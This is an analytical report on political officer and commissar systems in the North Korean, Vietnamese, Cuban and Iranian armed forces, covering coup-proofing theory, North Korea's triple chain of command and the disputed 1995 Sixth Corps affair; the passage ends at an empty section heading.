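# Political officer systems in the North Korean, Vietnamese, Cuban and Iranian armed forces

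## What is a political officer for?

A political officer is an officer or official inside a military unit who answers to the ruling party or leader for the unit's loyalty. Political officers report to the party or leader through their own hierarchy, separate from the ordinary chain of command. Soviet Russia created the best-known form of the job, the commissar, in 1918, and China's army has commissars today. North Korea, Vietnam and Cuba maintain such hierarchies on behalf of a communist party. In Iran, clerics run the hierarchy for the Supreme Leader, the cleric who heads the state and commands its armed forces.

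### The ruler's problem

A ruler needs an army strong enough to beat his enemies, but such an army can also remove him. *Right or Wrong?* (Feaver 2025) treats this as the central concern of civil-military relations theory. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of irregular leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

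The usual version of the dilemma has a grim logic: the worse the foreign threat, the bigger the army, and the bigger the army, the likelier the coup. McMahon and Slantchev think this is wrong, and their model shows why. A general of competence θ with resources m beats an opponent with resources n with probability θm / (θm + n). The ruler's own guards count as 1 and the outside threat as T. If the general stays loyal he enjoys a benefit b from the existing order; if he takes over he enjoys 1; trying costs him c. But whoever holds power afterwards must still beat the outside threat. It follows that a coup pays only when

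p(T) × (p(1) − b) > c

where p(T) is the general's chance of beating the threat and p(1) his chance of beating the ruler's guards. For an army of a given size, a larger threat lowers p(T) and shrinks the prize. A general who expects an invasion gains little by seizing a palace he is about to lose. The danger comes back when the general knows the threat better than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy may then pay for an army that has little to fear from anyone, himself included.

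The inequality helps show what political officers might do, though McMahon and Slantchev do not discuss them here. Promoting loyal officers raises b. Requiring a second signature on orders makes a coup harder to carry out, which lowers p(1). A political officer who reads the same dispatches as the general gives the ruler another source on what the army knows.

Such measures are called coup-proofing, a term for anything a ruler does to make a military seizure of power harder. In *Coup-proofing*, Quinlivan found that rulers in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria relied on special loyalties and on adequately funded parallel militaries and internal security agencies, and that they also encouraged expertise in the regular army. Parallel militaries are a form of counterbalancing, which means keeping two or more armed forces so that each can check the other. In a Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book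 Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin stresses that the extra force must report to the regime outside the military chain of command. Iran set up such a force, the Revolutionary Guards, in 1979. In *Preventing Coups d’état*, De Bruin (2018) found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed.

A political officer applies the same principle inside a single unit. He costs far less than a second army, but he is also much easier to overpower, since he lives among the people he watches. Leon Trotsky, who ran the Red Army in its first years, evidently saw this difficulty. In his April 1918 decree on commissars, he declared the commissar's person inviolable and made assaulting him an extremely serious crime against the state (Trotsky 1918, *Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars*).

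### Four powers

A political officer may teach doctrine, decide careers, report on commanders, and approve or block orders. These jobs differ greatly in importance, and a system can assign some without the others. Much confusion about "commissars" comes from assuming that they always hold all these powers.

Teaching is the political officer's most visible job. It includes lectures, study sessions and films, and in Iran also Quranic instruction and lessons on why soldiers must obey the Supreme Leader. In *The Supreme Leader and the Guard*, Golkar (2019) ranks indoctrination as Iran's most important method of control, arguing that willing obedience is more stable than forced obedience. He also concedes that it is hard to tell how many of the men believe what they hear, and that some go along to get promoted.

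Promotion also depends on political conformity. In North Korea, according to NK Leadership Watch, a website that tracks the country's elite, superiors score each soldier's "party life", meaning his conduct in political meetings and study, and use the score as the main criterion for advancement. Iranian officers need a certificate of ideological competence to be promoted, whatever their professional record. A ruler who controls promotion this way doesn't have to persuade every officer, but he gives them all a strong reason to fake conviction.

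It is harder to establish what political officers report about commanders, even in China, where outsiders can read many of the rules. Lim writes in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?* (2026) that the commissar gives the commander's superior his view of the commander's performance. The US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM) disagrees. Its *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025) states that the political officer makes no specific input to the evaluation, though he does report on the commander's loyalty and adherence to party policy. T2COM relies on a Chinese manual from 2003 and Lim on an American study from 2020, so practice may have changed between those dates. The difference probably matters little to the commander, because a bad report on his loyalty would hurt him whether or not it was part of his evaluation.

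Power over orders makes a political officer a commissar in the full sense, with rank and authority comparable to the commander's. That power can still be limited. Under Trotsky's decree the commissar countersigned orders, but by signing he vouched only for the motive behind them. If he thought an order militarily foolish, he had to let it stand and complain to the council above. He could countermand it only if he had grounds to suspect counterrevolution. Commissars seem to have had more power in practice. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Political commissar* says they could veto commanders' orders until 1924, which irritated professional officers. In China, Li writes, the commissar has the same grade as the commander and may co-sign his orders.

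### One order, three routes

A hypothetical battalion of 500 soldiers is in barracks an hour's drive from the capital. Its staff has drafted an order to leave at two in the morning and occupy a road bridge. This may be a sensible defence against a raid or the opening move of a coup, and the written order would look the same in either case.

Under single command, one commander decides and any political officer serves as his deputy. A battalion commander, for example, may ask his deputy's opinion of a plan before signing it, but does not have to. The deputy explains the mission to the companies. If he suspects treason, he can telephone his own superiors, but the operation goes ahead in the meantime. The Soviet Union adopted this rule in October 1942, in a decree that made commanders wholly responsible for the political as well as the military life of their units. The full text is in Seventeen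 Moments in Soviet History's *Abolition of Military Commissars* (1942).

Under dual command, the commander and the political commissar share authority over the unit. Both see the same reports, and both must sign each order. Under Trotsky's rules, a commissar who thinks an order is only a military mistake lets it go ahead and sends his objection to his superiors. If he thinks the commander is moving against the government, he stops the order, so a commander planning a coup must first recruit the commissar or detain him.

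The third route runs through a party committee, a group of party members in a unit who decide or approve matters collectively for the party. If the battalion follows the Chinese procedure that T2COM describes, the staff drafts the plan, the committee reviews it, the political officer approves it for the party, and the commander gives final approval. The political officer usually chairs the committee as its secretary, with the commander as deputy secretary. Both must accept its vote, so a plotter would need to win over the committee. According to the East Asian Institute (2023), the committee handles all important issues in the unit, not just party business.

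Otherwise, he would need to declare an emergency. Chinese rules let the commander or the political officer act alone when time is short, provided the committee reviews the decision afterwards. This exception helps a battalion reach the bridge on time in a real raid, but it also lets a coup plotter send the battalion there before the committee has voted, and a review the next morning may come too late to stop the coup. Lim admits that the definition of an emergency can be too vague.

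Dual command and party committees can be combined, as they are in China's army. The committee makes decisions, then the commander carries out the military part and the commissar carries out the political part.

### Where the designs came from

The Soviet Union supplied more than one model because it repeatedly changed its own system. The Bolsheviks needed the technical skill of the tsar's former officers but did not trust them, so they paired them with commissars. Single command became more common in the later 1920s and the 1930s, but commissars were back by 1937. In August 1940 the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet turned them into deputies for the sake of "full unity of command", in the words of the decree in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Commissars Converted into Political Deputies* (1940). Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Political Administration of the Red Army* (1941) records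 that in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, the Presidium restored them as the commander's equals in responsibility. Fifteen months later it abolished them again. China's communists appointed their first commissars in 1929 and kept them. *China's Military Political Commissar System in Comparative Perspective* (Allen, Chao and Kinsella, 2013) describes political officers from the top of the army down to the company, with none in platoons or squads. North Korea, Vietnam and Cuba borrowed from these models and could choose between a commissar who shares command and a deputy who does not.

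Iran's system has different origins. Like the Bolsheviks, the clerics who took power in 1979 inherited an army full of the old ruler's officers, but they had no communist party to supply political officers and did not want one. Their authority rested on *velayat-e faqih*, the guardianship of the jurist, a doctrine that gives a senior Shia cleric political rule. Golkar traces the Ideological-Political Organizations, the clergy-led bodies inside each Iranian force, to the new regime's effort to control the army and rid it of people it considered un-Islamic. He calls their directors "clerical commissars", and they do serve a similar function. But they also check regulations against Islamic law and answer soldiers' religious questions, using only the Supreme Leader's opinions. The Supreme Leader appoints them personally and they depend on his patronage, whereas a Chinese commissar works with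 a committee.

### The soldier's objection

Most professional officers elsewhere would dislike all of this because it departs from unity of command, which US Army doctrine makes a principle of war and which requires a single commander to direct all forces toward one objective. Lim, an infantry major in the Singapore Army writing for Marine Corps University Press, gives a fair account of the case against dual command. Two people decide more slowly than one, and if they disagree, nobody has clear authority to settle it. Subordinates may hear two versions of an order, or take sides. Each leader may go along with the other to keep the peace, and a commander who knows his colleague is watching him has good reason to avoid initiative. T2COM concludes that an enemy of China should aggravate quarrels between commanders and political officers and slow the committees down.

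Lim first replies that most military decisions are not urgent. Commanders already consult their staffs, and American commanders also accept limits from military lawyers and State Department foreign policy advisers. A commissar can also take work off the commander. In China he handles morale, welfare and administration as well as political work. Lim thinks such an officer could leave the commander free to fight by explaining to the troops what a war is for, which he says American commanders did badly in Vietnam and the Middle East. A commissar can be useful in battle too. When a Chinese frigate fought Vietnamese forces at Johnson South Reef in 1988, its commissar took over from the captain.

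Moscow made the same argument in its decree of July 1941, which justified the return of commissars partly on the ground that war had complicated the work of regimental and divisional commanders, who needed every possible help. By October 1942 the Presidium had concluded that commissars could become "a drag" on the running of the troops. It added that the system had grown out of distrust of the officer corps, and that the distrust no longer had a basis. Official explanations deserve some suspicion, but this one acknowledges the trade-off. Commissars slow command, but they are still useful to a ruler who fears his officers more than he fears delay.

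Lim's own proposal tends to confirm this. His ideal political officer might rank one step below the commander, serve at brigade or regimental level and above, and spend less time policing opinions. This is a sensible staff post, close to the deputy's in the single-command system, but it largely abandons the ruler's original purpose. Lim's reply is a much better defence of political officers who help commanders than of those who guard against disloyalty, the kind nervous rulers want.

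### Four systems compared

The evidence for the comparison below is uneven. The Iranian entries describe the situation in 2019 and rely mainly on the forces' charters and officials' statements, which Golkar assembled. The North Korean entries combine the ruling party's charter with NK Leadership Watch's compilation, as of 2018. Vietnam's rule on appointment comes from its constitution. The other Vietnamese entries and all the Cuban ones give only the conventional outline of each system and deserve less confidence.

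| State and body | Who appoints its head | Lowest level reached | Teaches doctrine | Decides careers | Reports on commanders | Approves or blocks orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea: General Political Bureau (GPB) | Party leadership, by inference from the director's removal after its 2017 inspection | Company | Yes | Yes, through party-life scores | Yes | Party committees lead military work; individual power to block orders unconfirmed |
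| Vietnam: General Political Department | State president, under the 2013 constitution | Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the party committee |
| Cuba: Political Directorate of the Revolutionary Armed Forces (FAR) | Unclear | Company | Yes | Unclear | Through party channels | No; single command |
| Iran: Ideological-Political Organization (IPO) in each force | Supreme Leader | Platoon | Yes | Yes, by granting or refusing ideological clearance | Yes, alongside a separate counterintelligence body | Checks regulations against Islamic law; no known veto over operational orders |

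## How do three chains of command run through North Korea's army?

A North Korean regiment has a commander, a political commissar and a security officer, each belonging to a separate hierarchy with headquarters in Pyongyang. *Army of the Indoctrinated* (Hutchinson, 2022) calls this a "triple reporting system", a term it takes from the analyst Robert Collins. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from North Koreans who have left and from South Korean government handbooks, which Hutchinson relies on. The ruling party's charter confirms that the party committees and the political hierarchy exist, but its articles on the army don't cover the secret police or the signing of orders.

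### The three hierarchies

Orders to train, move or fight come down the commander's chain. Kim Jong Un, as supreme commander, issues them through the General Staff, whose Operations Bureau plans operations and connects him with the ground, naval and air commands. In the ground forces, the orders then pass through corps, division, regiment and battalion to the company. According to NK Leadership Watch's *KPA General Staff*, the other headquarters must obey the General Staff on military matters, but the General Staff takes no part in political or security management.

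The political chain starts at the General Political Bureau (GPB), the party's political hierarchy inside the army, which has ranked above the General Staff since the 1970s. Kim Dong Su's *Analysis of Organizational System of NK People's Army* (2022) describes its lower levels most fully. Kim is a former North Korean diplomat, so he knows the party system from inside but may not know barracks life at first hand. He writes that the GPB cannot order military operations but can supervise them, and that it can reprimand, punish or replace a commander it judges disloyal or incapable.

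The Military Security Command, the army's secret police, runs the security chain. It investigates crimes by soldiers, holds preliminary hearings and carries out executions. It also monitors unit movements, which could alert it to a coup. According to Kim Dong Su, its officers are allowed to follow and eavesdrop on commanders, but not party secretaries or political officers. Commanders are therefore watched by both security and political officers, while political officers have to worry only about their own superiors and the party.

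The table follows Kim Dong Su for the political chain and Hutchinson for the security chain.

| Level | Commander's chain | Political chain | Security chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyongyang | General Staff | GPB | Military Security Command |
| Corps and division | Commander | Commissar, political department, party committee | Security officers |
| Regiment | Commander | Commissar, political department, party committee | Security officer |
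| Battalion | Commander | Political officer with two political officials, party committee | Security officer |
| Company | Commander | One political officer, party cell | Security officer, if "each unit level" includes companies |

Hutchinson writes that the political chain reaches one level further down, to the platoon. He uses the title of commissar only for political officers at the higher levels. Those in battalions and companies are closer to instructors, who run study sessions and party meetings.

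Accounts differ on who sits at the top of the security chain. The *2020 Defence White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense places the Military Security Command directly under Kim Jong Un, alongside the GPB and the General Staff. Hutchinson writes that the party controls it through the GPB, although Kim also gives it direct orders. The difference matters because a GPB director who handled security reports could suppress one that embarrassed him. Hutchinson also writes that all three chains report separately to the party, which is hard to reconcile with the GPB's role as an intermediary unless orders and reports take different routes.

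### The party above the army

The party's highest military body is the Central Military Commission, which Kim Jong Un chairs. Between party congresses it decides how to carry out the party's military policy and guides the defence industry. *Military Structure and Organization*, an undated Federation of American Scientists (FAS) text evidently from the late 1990s, quotes an older version of the charter that gave the commission the power to "direct the troops". The later article that Hutchinson quotes refers to guidance and resolving debates. The difference may matter little in practice, since Kim can always act as supreme commander instead.

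A separate army party committee guides all the party organisations in the armed forces. Under Article 47 of the charter, it works directly under the party's Central Committee and reports to it. The full army committee meets only about twice a year, so the GPB, whose director also chairs the committee, does its daily work. Lower levels are organised similarly. A division's party committee makes decisions, and the division's political department makes sure they are carried out.

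The Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) supervises the GPB from outside the army. It is formally one of many departments under the Central Committee, but Collins considers it the heart of the party. Kim Dong Su describes two of its sections that deal with soldiers. Section 13 covers party life and receives frequent reports through the GPB on operations, administration, security work and officers' ideological leanings. Section 4 makes the final decision on appointments to brigade and division command and above. The OGD also sends Kim Jong Un assessments of officers' loyalty. Its inspections are the highest-level ones the army can face, and they have preceded the fall of GPB leaders.

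This limits what a GPB director can do with his network. He has political officers in every regiment, but he cannot put his own man in charge of a division without approval from officials who don't work for him. Those officials command no soldiers. The party has since added another outside check. According to reports that Hutchinson collects, a Military Government Guidance Department began work by March 2020 with authority to inspect generals and monitor the GPB's own department heads.

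### From party cells to commissars

North Korea's armed forces began without party organisations. In December 1946 the party's Central Committee decided to keep them out of the railway defence force, a forerunner of the army, so that it would not become "the party's army". Woo (2024), in *Personalist Dictatorship and Political Roles of the Military in North Korea*, traces this policy to the weak position of Kim Il Sung, the state's founder and Kim Jong Un's grandfather. Kim's former guerrilla comrades held nearly all the top posts when the army was officially founded in 1948, but only four of the 43 seats on an early Central Committee, so party cells could have let his rivals into the one institution he dominated.

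He changed his mind during the Korean War. After the American landing at Incheon in 1950, his army retreated north in disorder, and he hurriedly installed party cells to restore discipline. FAS dates the Central Committee's decision to October of that year, when the GPB also appeared. The change had little effect for some time because commanders still had more power than the party officials in their units.

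Kim Il Sung then spent most of the decade taking over the party. He blamed rivals for the failed war and survived an attempt to vote him out in 1956. In 1958 the Central Committee dismissed the GPB's director along with hundreds of officers from factions with Soviet or Chinese ties. That year the party also formally established the army party committee, and in 1961 it wrote the rules for party organisations in the army into its charter. Political officers serve whoever controls the party, so they became useful to Kim only after he had defeated his rivals within it.

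Commissars came last, in 1969 according to FAS. Kim Dong Su quotes a statement from January of that year in which Kim Jong Il, the founder's son, called the commissar the party's representative in the unit. Around this time, Kim Il Sung was purging generals from his own guerrilla group, including the defence minister and the chief of staff, after armed raids on South Korea in 1968. Neither FAS nor Woo connects the new posts with the purge, but the timing suggests that Kim Il Sung no longer trusted even old comrades to command alone.

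### A regiment gets orders to move

If the General Staff wants an infantry regiment to leave its barracks and guard a port, the Operations Bureau drafts the order and the chief of the General Staff approves it. The order then goes down through the corps and the division to the regiment. NK Leadership Watch's account of the General Staff supports this outline. Even the Operations Bureau has a party secretary and a security adviser, according to Kim Dong Su, the only source for this detail.

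A regimental commander has to involve the commissar. Hutchinson writes that a directive takes effect only once the political officer has co-signed it, and FAS and Woo describe the same rule. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hutchinson took the point from a 2017 handbook of South Korea's Unification Ministry and Woo cites his own earlier article. Kim Dong Su describes a looser arrangement, in which the commander must consult the commissar on important operations, training and administration, and the commissar may stop an order that violates party policy. The charter requires party committees to strengthen party leadership in military work, but its articles on the army don't mention a signature. The commissar can therefore probably keep the regiment in its barracks, but it is less certain whether he must sign every movement order or only the important ones.

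The regiment's party committee, which Kim Dong Su calls the unit's collective leading body, may also have to meet. According to Hutchinson, the commissar presides. North Korea may well have an emergency exception like China's, since an army that expects war at short notice would need one, but this is a guess.

Once the regiment is on the road, its commander, commissar and security officer each send a report. The commander's goes to the division and on towards the General Staff. The commissar's goes through the political departments to the GPB, which passes what it learns to Section 13 of the OGD. The security officer tells his own headquarters that the regiment has moved. Collins points out that this burdens the commander, who must make sure his report agrees with the other two. He can't easily leave out a lost truck or a late arrival.

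If the commissar refuses to sign, the regiment stays where it is, and presumably both men appeal to their superiors until someone high enough overrules one of them. It is unclear how they settle a deadlock; FAS says only that the system causes conflicts between commanders and political officers. A commander who refuses an order that the commissar supports is in much greater danger, because the GPB can punish or replace him and the Military Security Command can investigate him. If Kim Dong Su is right about Section 4's threshold, removing the commander would not need its approval, because a regiment ranks below a brigade.

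The commander and commissar might also agree to move without any order from above. The security officer could raise the alarm but apparently could not forbid the move, since none of the accounts describes his signature as required. If the regiment then drove towards Kim Jong Un's residence, it would meet the Guard Command, a separate force that protects him and trains to suppress coups. Plotters would have a much better chance if they recruited the commissar and the security officer beforehand, and some accounts of the Sixth Corps affair of 1995 describe such collusion.

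### Confession and promotion

Officers encounter the political chain far more often in meetings than in disputes over orders. Party members attend weekly and monthly criticism sessions in their cells and a larger one every quarter. As Kim Dong Su describes them, each member confesses his failings in political study, attendance, speech, behaviour and thinking. Members then criticise one another. After an inspection from above, the unit holds an extra meeting of "ideological struggle". A soldier who keeps quiet about a friend's careless remark risks someone else raising it in front of them both.

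The political instructor organises much of this at company level and tracks what the officers do and where they go. NK Leadership Watch describes the meetings themselves as a means of surveillance. The system also covers soldiers outside the party, because the charter makes the party committees responsible for the youth league.

Party membership matters to an ambitious officer because party standing counts for more than military rank. For example, according to Kim Dong Su, a corps commander who sits on the Central Committee drives a car with a licence plate beginning with 216, for Kim Jong Il's birthday on 16 February, and the party's transport office looks after the car. A corps commander without a party post gets an ordinary military plate.

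The GPB's personnel section handles promotions and postings for enlisted men and non-commissioned officers, while the OGD scrutinises officers' careers. Between assignments, commanders and generals go automatically to the Kim Il Sung University of Politics, which the GPB runs. Generals spend 12 weeks there in political study, debriefing and self-criticism. The party also sends senior officers there as a punishment short of demotion. The OGD holds its own lectures for division leaders and other senior officers, which last 15 days and include more ideological struggle.

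This activity has not produced uniform belief. Hutchinson cites a report by Daily NK, a South Korean outlet with informants in the North, that the authorities publicly executed a senior colonel of the Third Corps in February 2021 for watching and possessing South Korean dramas. A month later the GPB reportedly ordered every unit to fight a "great ideological battle" against South Korean culture. Sources said soldiers were only becoming more curious about it. These informants are anonymous and nobody can check their accounts, but the campaign suggests that weekly confession had not produced the beliefs the GPB wanted.

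### Political work and the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine took North Korean soldiers abroad, where they could surrender to the enemy. South Korea estimates that at least 15,000 went to help Russia retake parts of its Kursk region, and that more than 6,000 died. Tatyana Gabrusenko writes in *What Role the Kursk Operation Plays in North Korea's Political Discourse*, an article in the Russian magazine *Profil*, that the mass desertion foreign observers had predicted did not happen. Some soldiers killed themselves to avoid capture.

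Kim Jong Un himself gave the best evidence that the regime wanted this. When he unveiled a memorial in late April 2026, he praised men who "unhesitatingly opted for self-blasting", in the translation published in the BBC's *Kim Jong Un praises troops who 'self-blasted' to avoid capture by Ukraine*. Fox News's *North Korea's extreme battlefield doctrine revealed by Kim Jong Un during speech* describes this as his first direct acknowledgement of the practice. Ripley (2026), in *Kim Jong Un praises soldier suicides, signals deepening role in Russia's war*, also found it unusually explicit.

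Praise for the dead doesn't prove that they had orders to kill themselves. South Korea's intelligence service, which is not a neutral source, says it found memos on dead soldiers that point to the practice. A prisoner in Ukraine told a South Korean broadcaster, "Everyone else blew themselves up. I failed." He was speaking on camera in captivity and may have been thinking of how his words would sound at home.

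There is also some physical evidence. In Sokolin (2026), *Ukrainian medics recall how they saved North Korean POW captured by Kyiv*, medics remember a prisoner with a large, self-inflicted jaw wound. They appear in a documentary by Ukraine's military, which has an interest in the story, but they treated the man themselves. Fox News relays a different report from the *Guardian*, that both captured soldiers tried to blow themselves up but were too badly injured to do it. The two versions may describe different moments.

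The link between the suicides and political officers is weaker. The BBC reports that North Korean soldiers learn to regard capture as treason. *In North Korea, soldiers are being taught to blow themselves up*, on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, repeats a Daily NK story about political classes held twice a week, with the slogan "Let's learn from the soldiers who blew themselves up." This testimony fits Kim's speech, but it is second-hand, comes from unnamed sources, and was republished in a country at war with these soldiers. The classes were also held in units in North Korea and used the suicides at the front as teaching material, so they can't have caused those earlier deaths.

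None of these accounts identifies a commissar in Kursk or describes his work there. Political officers probably accompanied the troops, given how the army is organized, but their enforcement of the rule against capture is an inference. Fear for relatives at home or shame in front of comrades could have led to the same deaths. A soldier's refusal to surrender to Ukrainians is also weak evidence of what he would do if his own general turned against Kim.

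### Does the army have power of its own?

Outsiders have often hoped or feared that North Korea's generals would become a political force, most of all under Kim Jong Il, who ruled from the 1990s until 2011 and adopted a policy of *songun*, or "military first". *Military-First Politics (Songun)* (2007) treats the military as the centre of the political system and compares that centre to the central nervous system. The political scientist Jongseok Woo thinks this confuses prominence with power. In *Songun Politics and the Political Weakness of the Military in North Korea* (2016), he argues that the army has little political weight despite its role as protector of the regime. He attributes this weakness to the institutions through which the leader controls the army: the GPB, the Central Military Commission and the National Defense Commission, which was then the state's top military body.

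In *Defining the Nature and Future of the Party–Military Relations in North Korea*, Woo (2018) contrasts control through the party, from the 1960s to the 1990s, with Kim Jong Il's more personal control between 1998 and 2008. In his view, the switch reflected the dictator's choice of method and did not make the army stronger or weaker.

If the generals had power of their own, they should have been able to protect their leading men from a ruler's purge, or at least make the purge damaging to him. Kim Jong Un purged many of his father's highest-ranking generals and moved authority back to the party, with no visible revolt. Ri Yong Ho, for example, was one of two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, and PBS noted that his purge left Choe Ryong Hae as the only one under Kim. This is good evidence for Woo, especially because Kim was young and new, and so presumably at his weakest.

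Hutchinson cites a US State Department estimate that North Korea spends almost a quarter of its gross domestic product on the military, the highest share among 169 countries. Generals who receive that much may have influence without threatening anyone, or Kim may want the weapons himself. The spending figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Woo's claim is safest if it is limited to the generals' inability so far to choose the leader or protect themselves from him.

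Woo's 2024 article makes the bolder claim that the army has stayed loyal because in the 1960s and 1970s it came to see itself as the Kim family's own force. His evidence includes slogans, speeches and Kim Il Sung's decision to move the army's official birthday from the date of its founding in 1948 to that of his guerrilla unit in 1932. These show what the leaders wanted officers to believe, but officers who believed none of it would behave in much the same way if they knew that a commissar and a security officer were reporting on them.

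Woo's phrase "unwavering loyalty" is also hard to reconcile with an episode he recounts. At a meeting of the party's Politburo in June 1976, several prominent leaders openly opposed the plan for Kim Jong Il to succeed his father, and the GPB's director was among those purged afterwards. If the director shared their doubts, the dissent had reached the man responsible for the army's loyalty. The article is also inconsistent about *songun*. Woo writes in one passage that Kim Jong Il created a system "dominated by the military", but in the conclusion he criticises other scholars for saying the same.

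His institutional explanation is stronger because it doesn't depend on what officers privately think, but it requires commanders, commissars and security officers to keep informing on one another. That became less reliable during the famine of the 1990s, when all of them had to find food.

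## What happened in North Korea's Sixth Corps in 1995?

In about 1995, Kim Jong Il's regime dissolved an army corps in the far north-east of North Korea. The Sixth Corps had its headquarters at Chongjin, the country's third-largest city. By Daily NK's count, it had three infantry divisions, four rocket brigades and an artillery division. Kim's father had died in July 1994, and a famine was beginning that killed an estimated two million people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Some accounts say that the corps's political officers led a plot against the new leader, joined by the men they were supposed to watch.

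### What is established

Most accounts agree that Kim Yong Chun, a career ground forces officer, commanded the corps in 1994, and that the authorities then accused its officers of serious crimes, executed some of them and dissolved the corps. NK Leadership Watch's *MAR Kim Yong Chun (1936-2018)*, the fullest account of his part, reports that he oversaw the investigation himself and that the dead included the corps's command staff. In October 1995 he became a vice marshal and chief of the General Staff, a post he held until 2007.

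In the late 1980s he was on the losing side of a quarrel with O Jin U, who was both defence minister and director of the GPB. Kim Jong Il removed him from office and sent him for "revolutionization", a form of political re-education. Later he was one of the few men Kim Jong Il allowed to hold a loaded gun near him on hunting trips. His work at Chongjin may have helped earn that trust.

The nearest thing to an official acknowledgement came when he died in August 2018. The party's Central Committee praised him in its obituary for "defending leader Kim Jong Il unto death" and for establishing the party's "unified leadership system across the army". NK Leadership Watch takes this as an allusion to the Sixth Corps. That is reasonable, but the quoted line doesn't mention a corps or a plot, and the Central Committee could have said the same of any loyal general who had run the General Staff for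 more than eleven years.

Kim Jong Il visited the headquarters of a Ninth Corps in the north in November 1997, according to Nakagawa's (2025) Japanese study *Kim Jong Il's Process of Taking Control of the Army*. Wikipedia's *VI Corps (North Korea)*, which collects the rival accounts, reports that the dissolved corps's troops went into the Ninth. The Ninth Corps was therefore probably in place as the replacement within about two years.

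Kim Yong Chun's role is less certain than the obituary suggests. In his *Historical Dictionary of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, Hoare, under *Kim Yeong-cheon*, writes that the corps "apparently mutinied" and that its former commander "escaped censure", which suggests that he avoided blame for the mutiny rather than investigated it. The historian Fyodor Tertitskiy, in *KPA Marshal Kim Yong Chun dead at 82*, thinks he quite likely ensured the state's survival, though the article's headline says questions about his role remain. The Washington Times (2024) reports that loyalists from Pyongyang stormed the headquarters. In one of Wikipedia's versions, Kim Jong Il's brother-in-law led the arresting troops and there was a firefight. If Kim Yong Chun had controlled his corps, loyalists would not have needed to storm its headquarters, so either the storming is an embellishment or he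 had lost control of his own staff.

### Coup or corruption?

In the most detailed coup story, which appeared in Daily NK in February 2011, the plotters meant to start an uprising in North Hamgyong Province and then march on Pyongyang. Wikipedia attributes a fuller account of the plan to the analysts Victor Cha and Nicholas Anderson, in which the corps would seize Chongjin's port, a university, a communications centre and missile sites, then link up with the neighbouring Seventh Corps. The Sixth Corps' leaders were supposedly angry that the government had decided to send no food to the region. The motive is believable, since Barbara Demick of the Los Angeles Times reported that food ran out in the province earlier than elsewhere, as quoted in Facts and Details' *Life in a Decaying North Korean Industrial City*.

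In the other version, the officers were stealing. The corps was close to the Chinese border and took part in cross-border trade, and it may have kept too much of the proceeds. Ward (2022), in *Why do dictators give economic power to their militaries?*, shows how an army unit could come to do this. From 1983 the regime let units set up offices to earn foreign currency, and these became widespread in the 1990s. The army's main trading company, Maebong, had a monopoly on export licences and took 3 per cent of the profits of other military exporters. Some exporters made illegal deals with civilian companies to avoid paying. Auditing was poor, and officers embezzled money.

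Demick wrote in 2005 that it was still unclear whether the affair was an attempted uprising or a corruption case. The Washington Times left the question open in 2024.

| Account | Date | Alleged offence | Alleged leaders | Discovery | Punishment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NK Leadership Watch | Between 1994 and October 1995 | Malfeasance and a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Il | Officers of the corps | The jilted lover of a member of the command staff informed the authorities | Execution of the command staff; death or prison for other officers | Good on Kim Yong Chun's career; gives no source for the informer |
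| Daily NK | 1996 | Planned coup | Political committees, with battalion commanders | Military Security Command | About 40 executions; 300 other severe punishments | Most detailed, but names no witness to the plot |
| Demick, in Facts and Details | 1995 | Uprising or corruption | Senior officers | Not given | Execution of senior officers | Good on what people from Chongjin believed; open about its uncertainty |
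| Hoare | 1995 | Apparent mutiny | Not given | Not given | Not given | Cautious, with little detail |
| Wikipedia | 1995, 1996 or 1997 | Coup, with illicit trade in the background | Leaders of the corps | Before the coup began | Arrest of 400 officers and their families, in one version | Second-hand; useful mainly for tracing claims |

The date is the easiest point to narrow down. If Kim Yong Chun ran the investigation before his promotion, as NK Leadership Watch reports, it was well advanced by October 1995. The later dates may reflect when the last units moved or when the sources heard the story. The numbers are harder to reconcile because the figure of 400 arrests includes relatives and Daily NK's figures apparently do not.

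The scale of the punishment is some evidence that more than smuggling was involved. Demick put the corps at about 40,000 men, and dissolving a force that size during a famine was a drastic response to theft when many other units were stealing too. But investigators had an incentive to find treason, since a plot against the leader would justify the executions and make the man who uncovered it a hero. Confessions from men facing death would also be unreliable.

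Both stories may be partly true, since officers who expect to be exposed for theft have a motive to strike first. This was most likely a large corruption case in which disloyal talk, real or extracted under interrogation, grew into an assassination plot. It is much less certain that anyone had set a date or given orders to troops.

### Did political officers lead it?

The claim that "political committees" led the plot comes from a single Daily NK article, which also implicates the province's chief party secretary and the deputy heads of its secret police and ordinary police. Wikipedia repeats the claim and credits it to the writer Kim So Yeol, so the two accounts should count as one source.

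The same article says the plot failed partly because political officers, commanders and security agents cross-check one another at every stage. It cites Hwang Jang Yop, a senior party official who defected in 1997, as saying that a coup is impossible because party organs are part of the military system. But if the party organs led this plot and security officials joined it, the cross-checking had already failed. The plot's failure would then be due to the other channels that Daily NK mentions, namely wiretaps by the Military Security Command and a separate officer in contact with Kim Jong Il's secretariat.

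If NK Leadership Watch is right about the jilted lover, even those channels may have failed to detect what was happening in the corps until that person came forward. Wikipedia gives another explanation, that the corps commander could not reach agreement with the senior political and security officers, in which case the division of authority worked as intended. Without knowing which account is correct, we can't count the affair as a success for the North Korean system.

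The list of suspects also fits the corruption explanation fairly well. A corps that smuggles goods through a port and across a guarded border has to share the profits with the political officers who could report it, the police who could stop the trucks and the provincial officials who control the warehouses. All of them could have been guilty of corruption without anyone planning a coup.

Interrogation records or internal party documents naming the corps's commissar would strongly support the claim that he was involved, as would testimony from an investigator or a surviving officer who had not just heard the story in Chongjin. Evidence that the provincial secretary and the commissar lost their posts at the same time would show that the regime punished them together, but not why. To establish a coup, researchers would want signs of military preparation, such as records of ammunition being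 issued or messages to the Seventh Corps.

### Why the rest of the army obeyed

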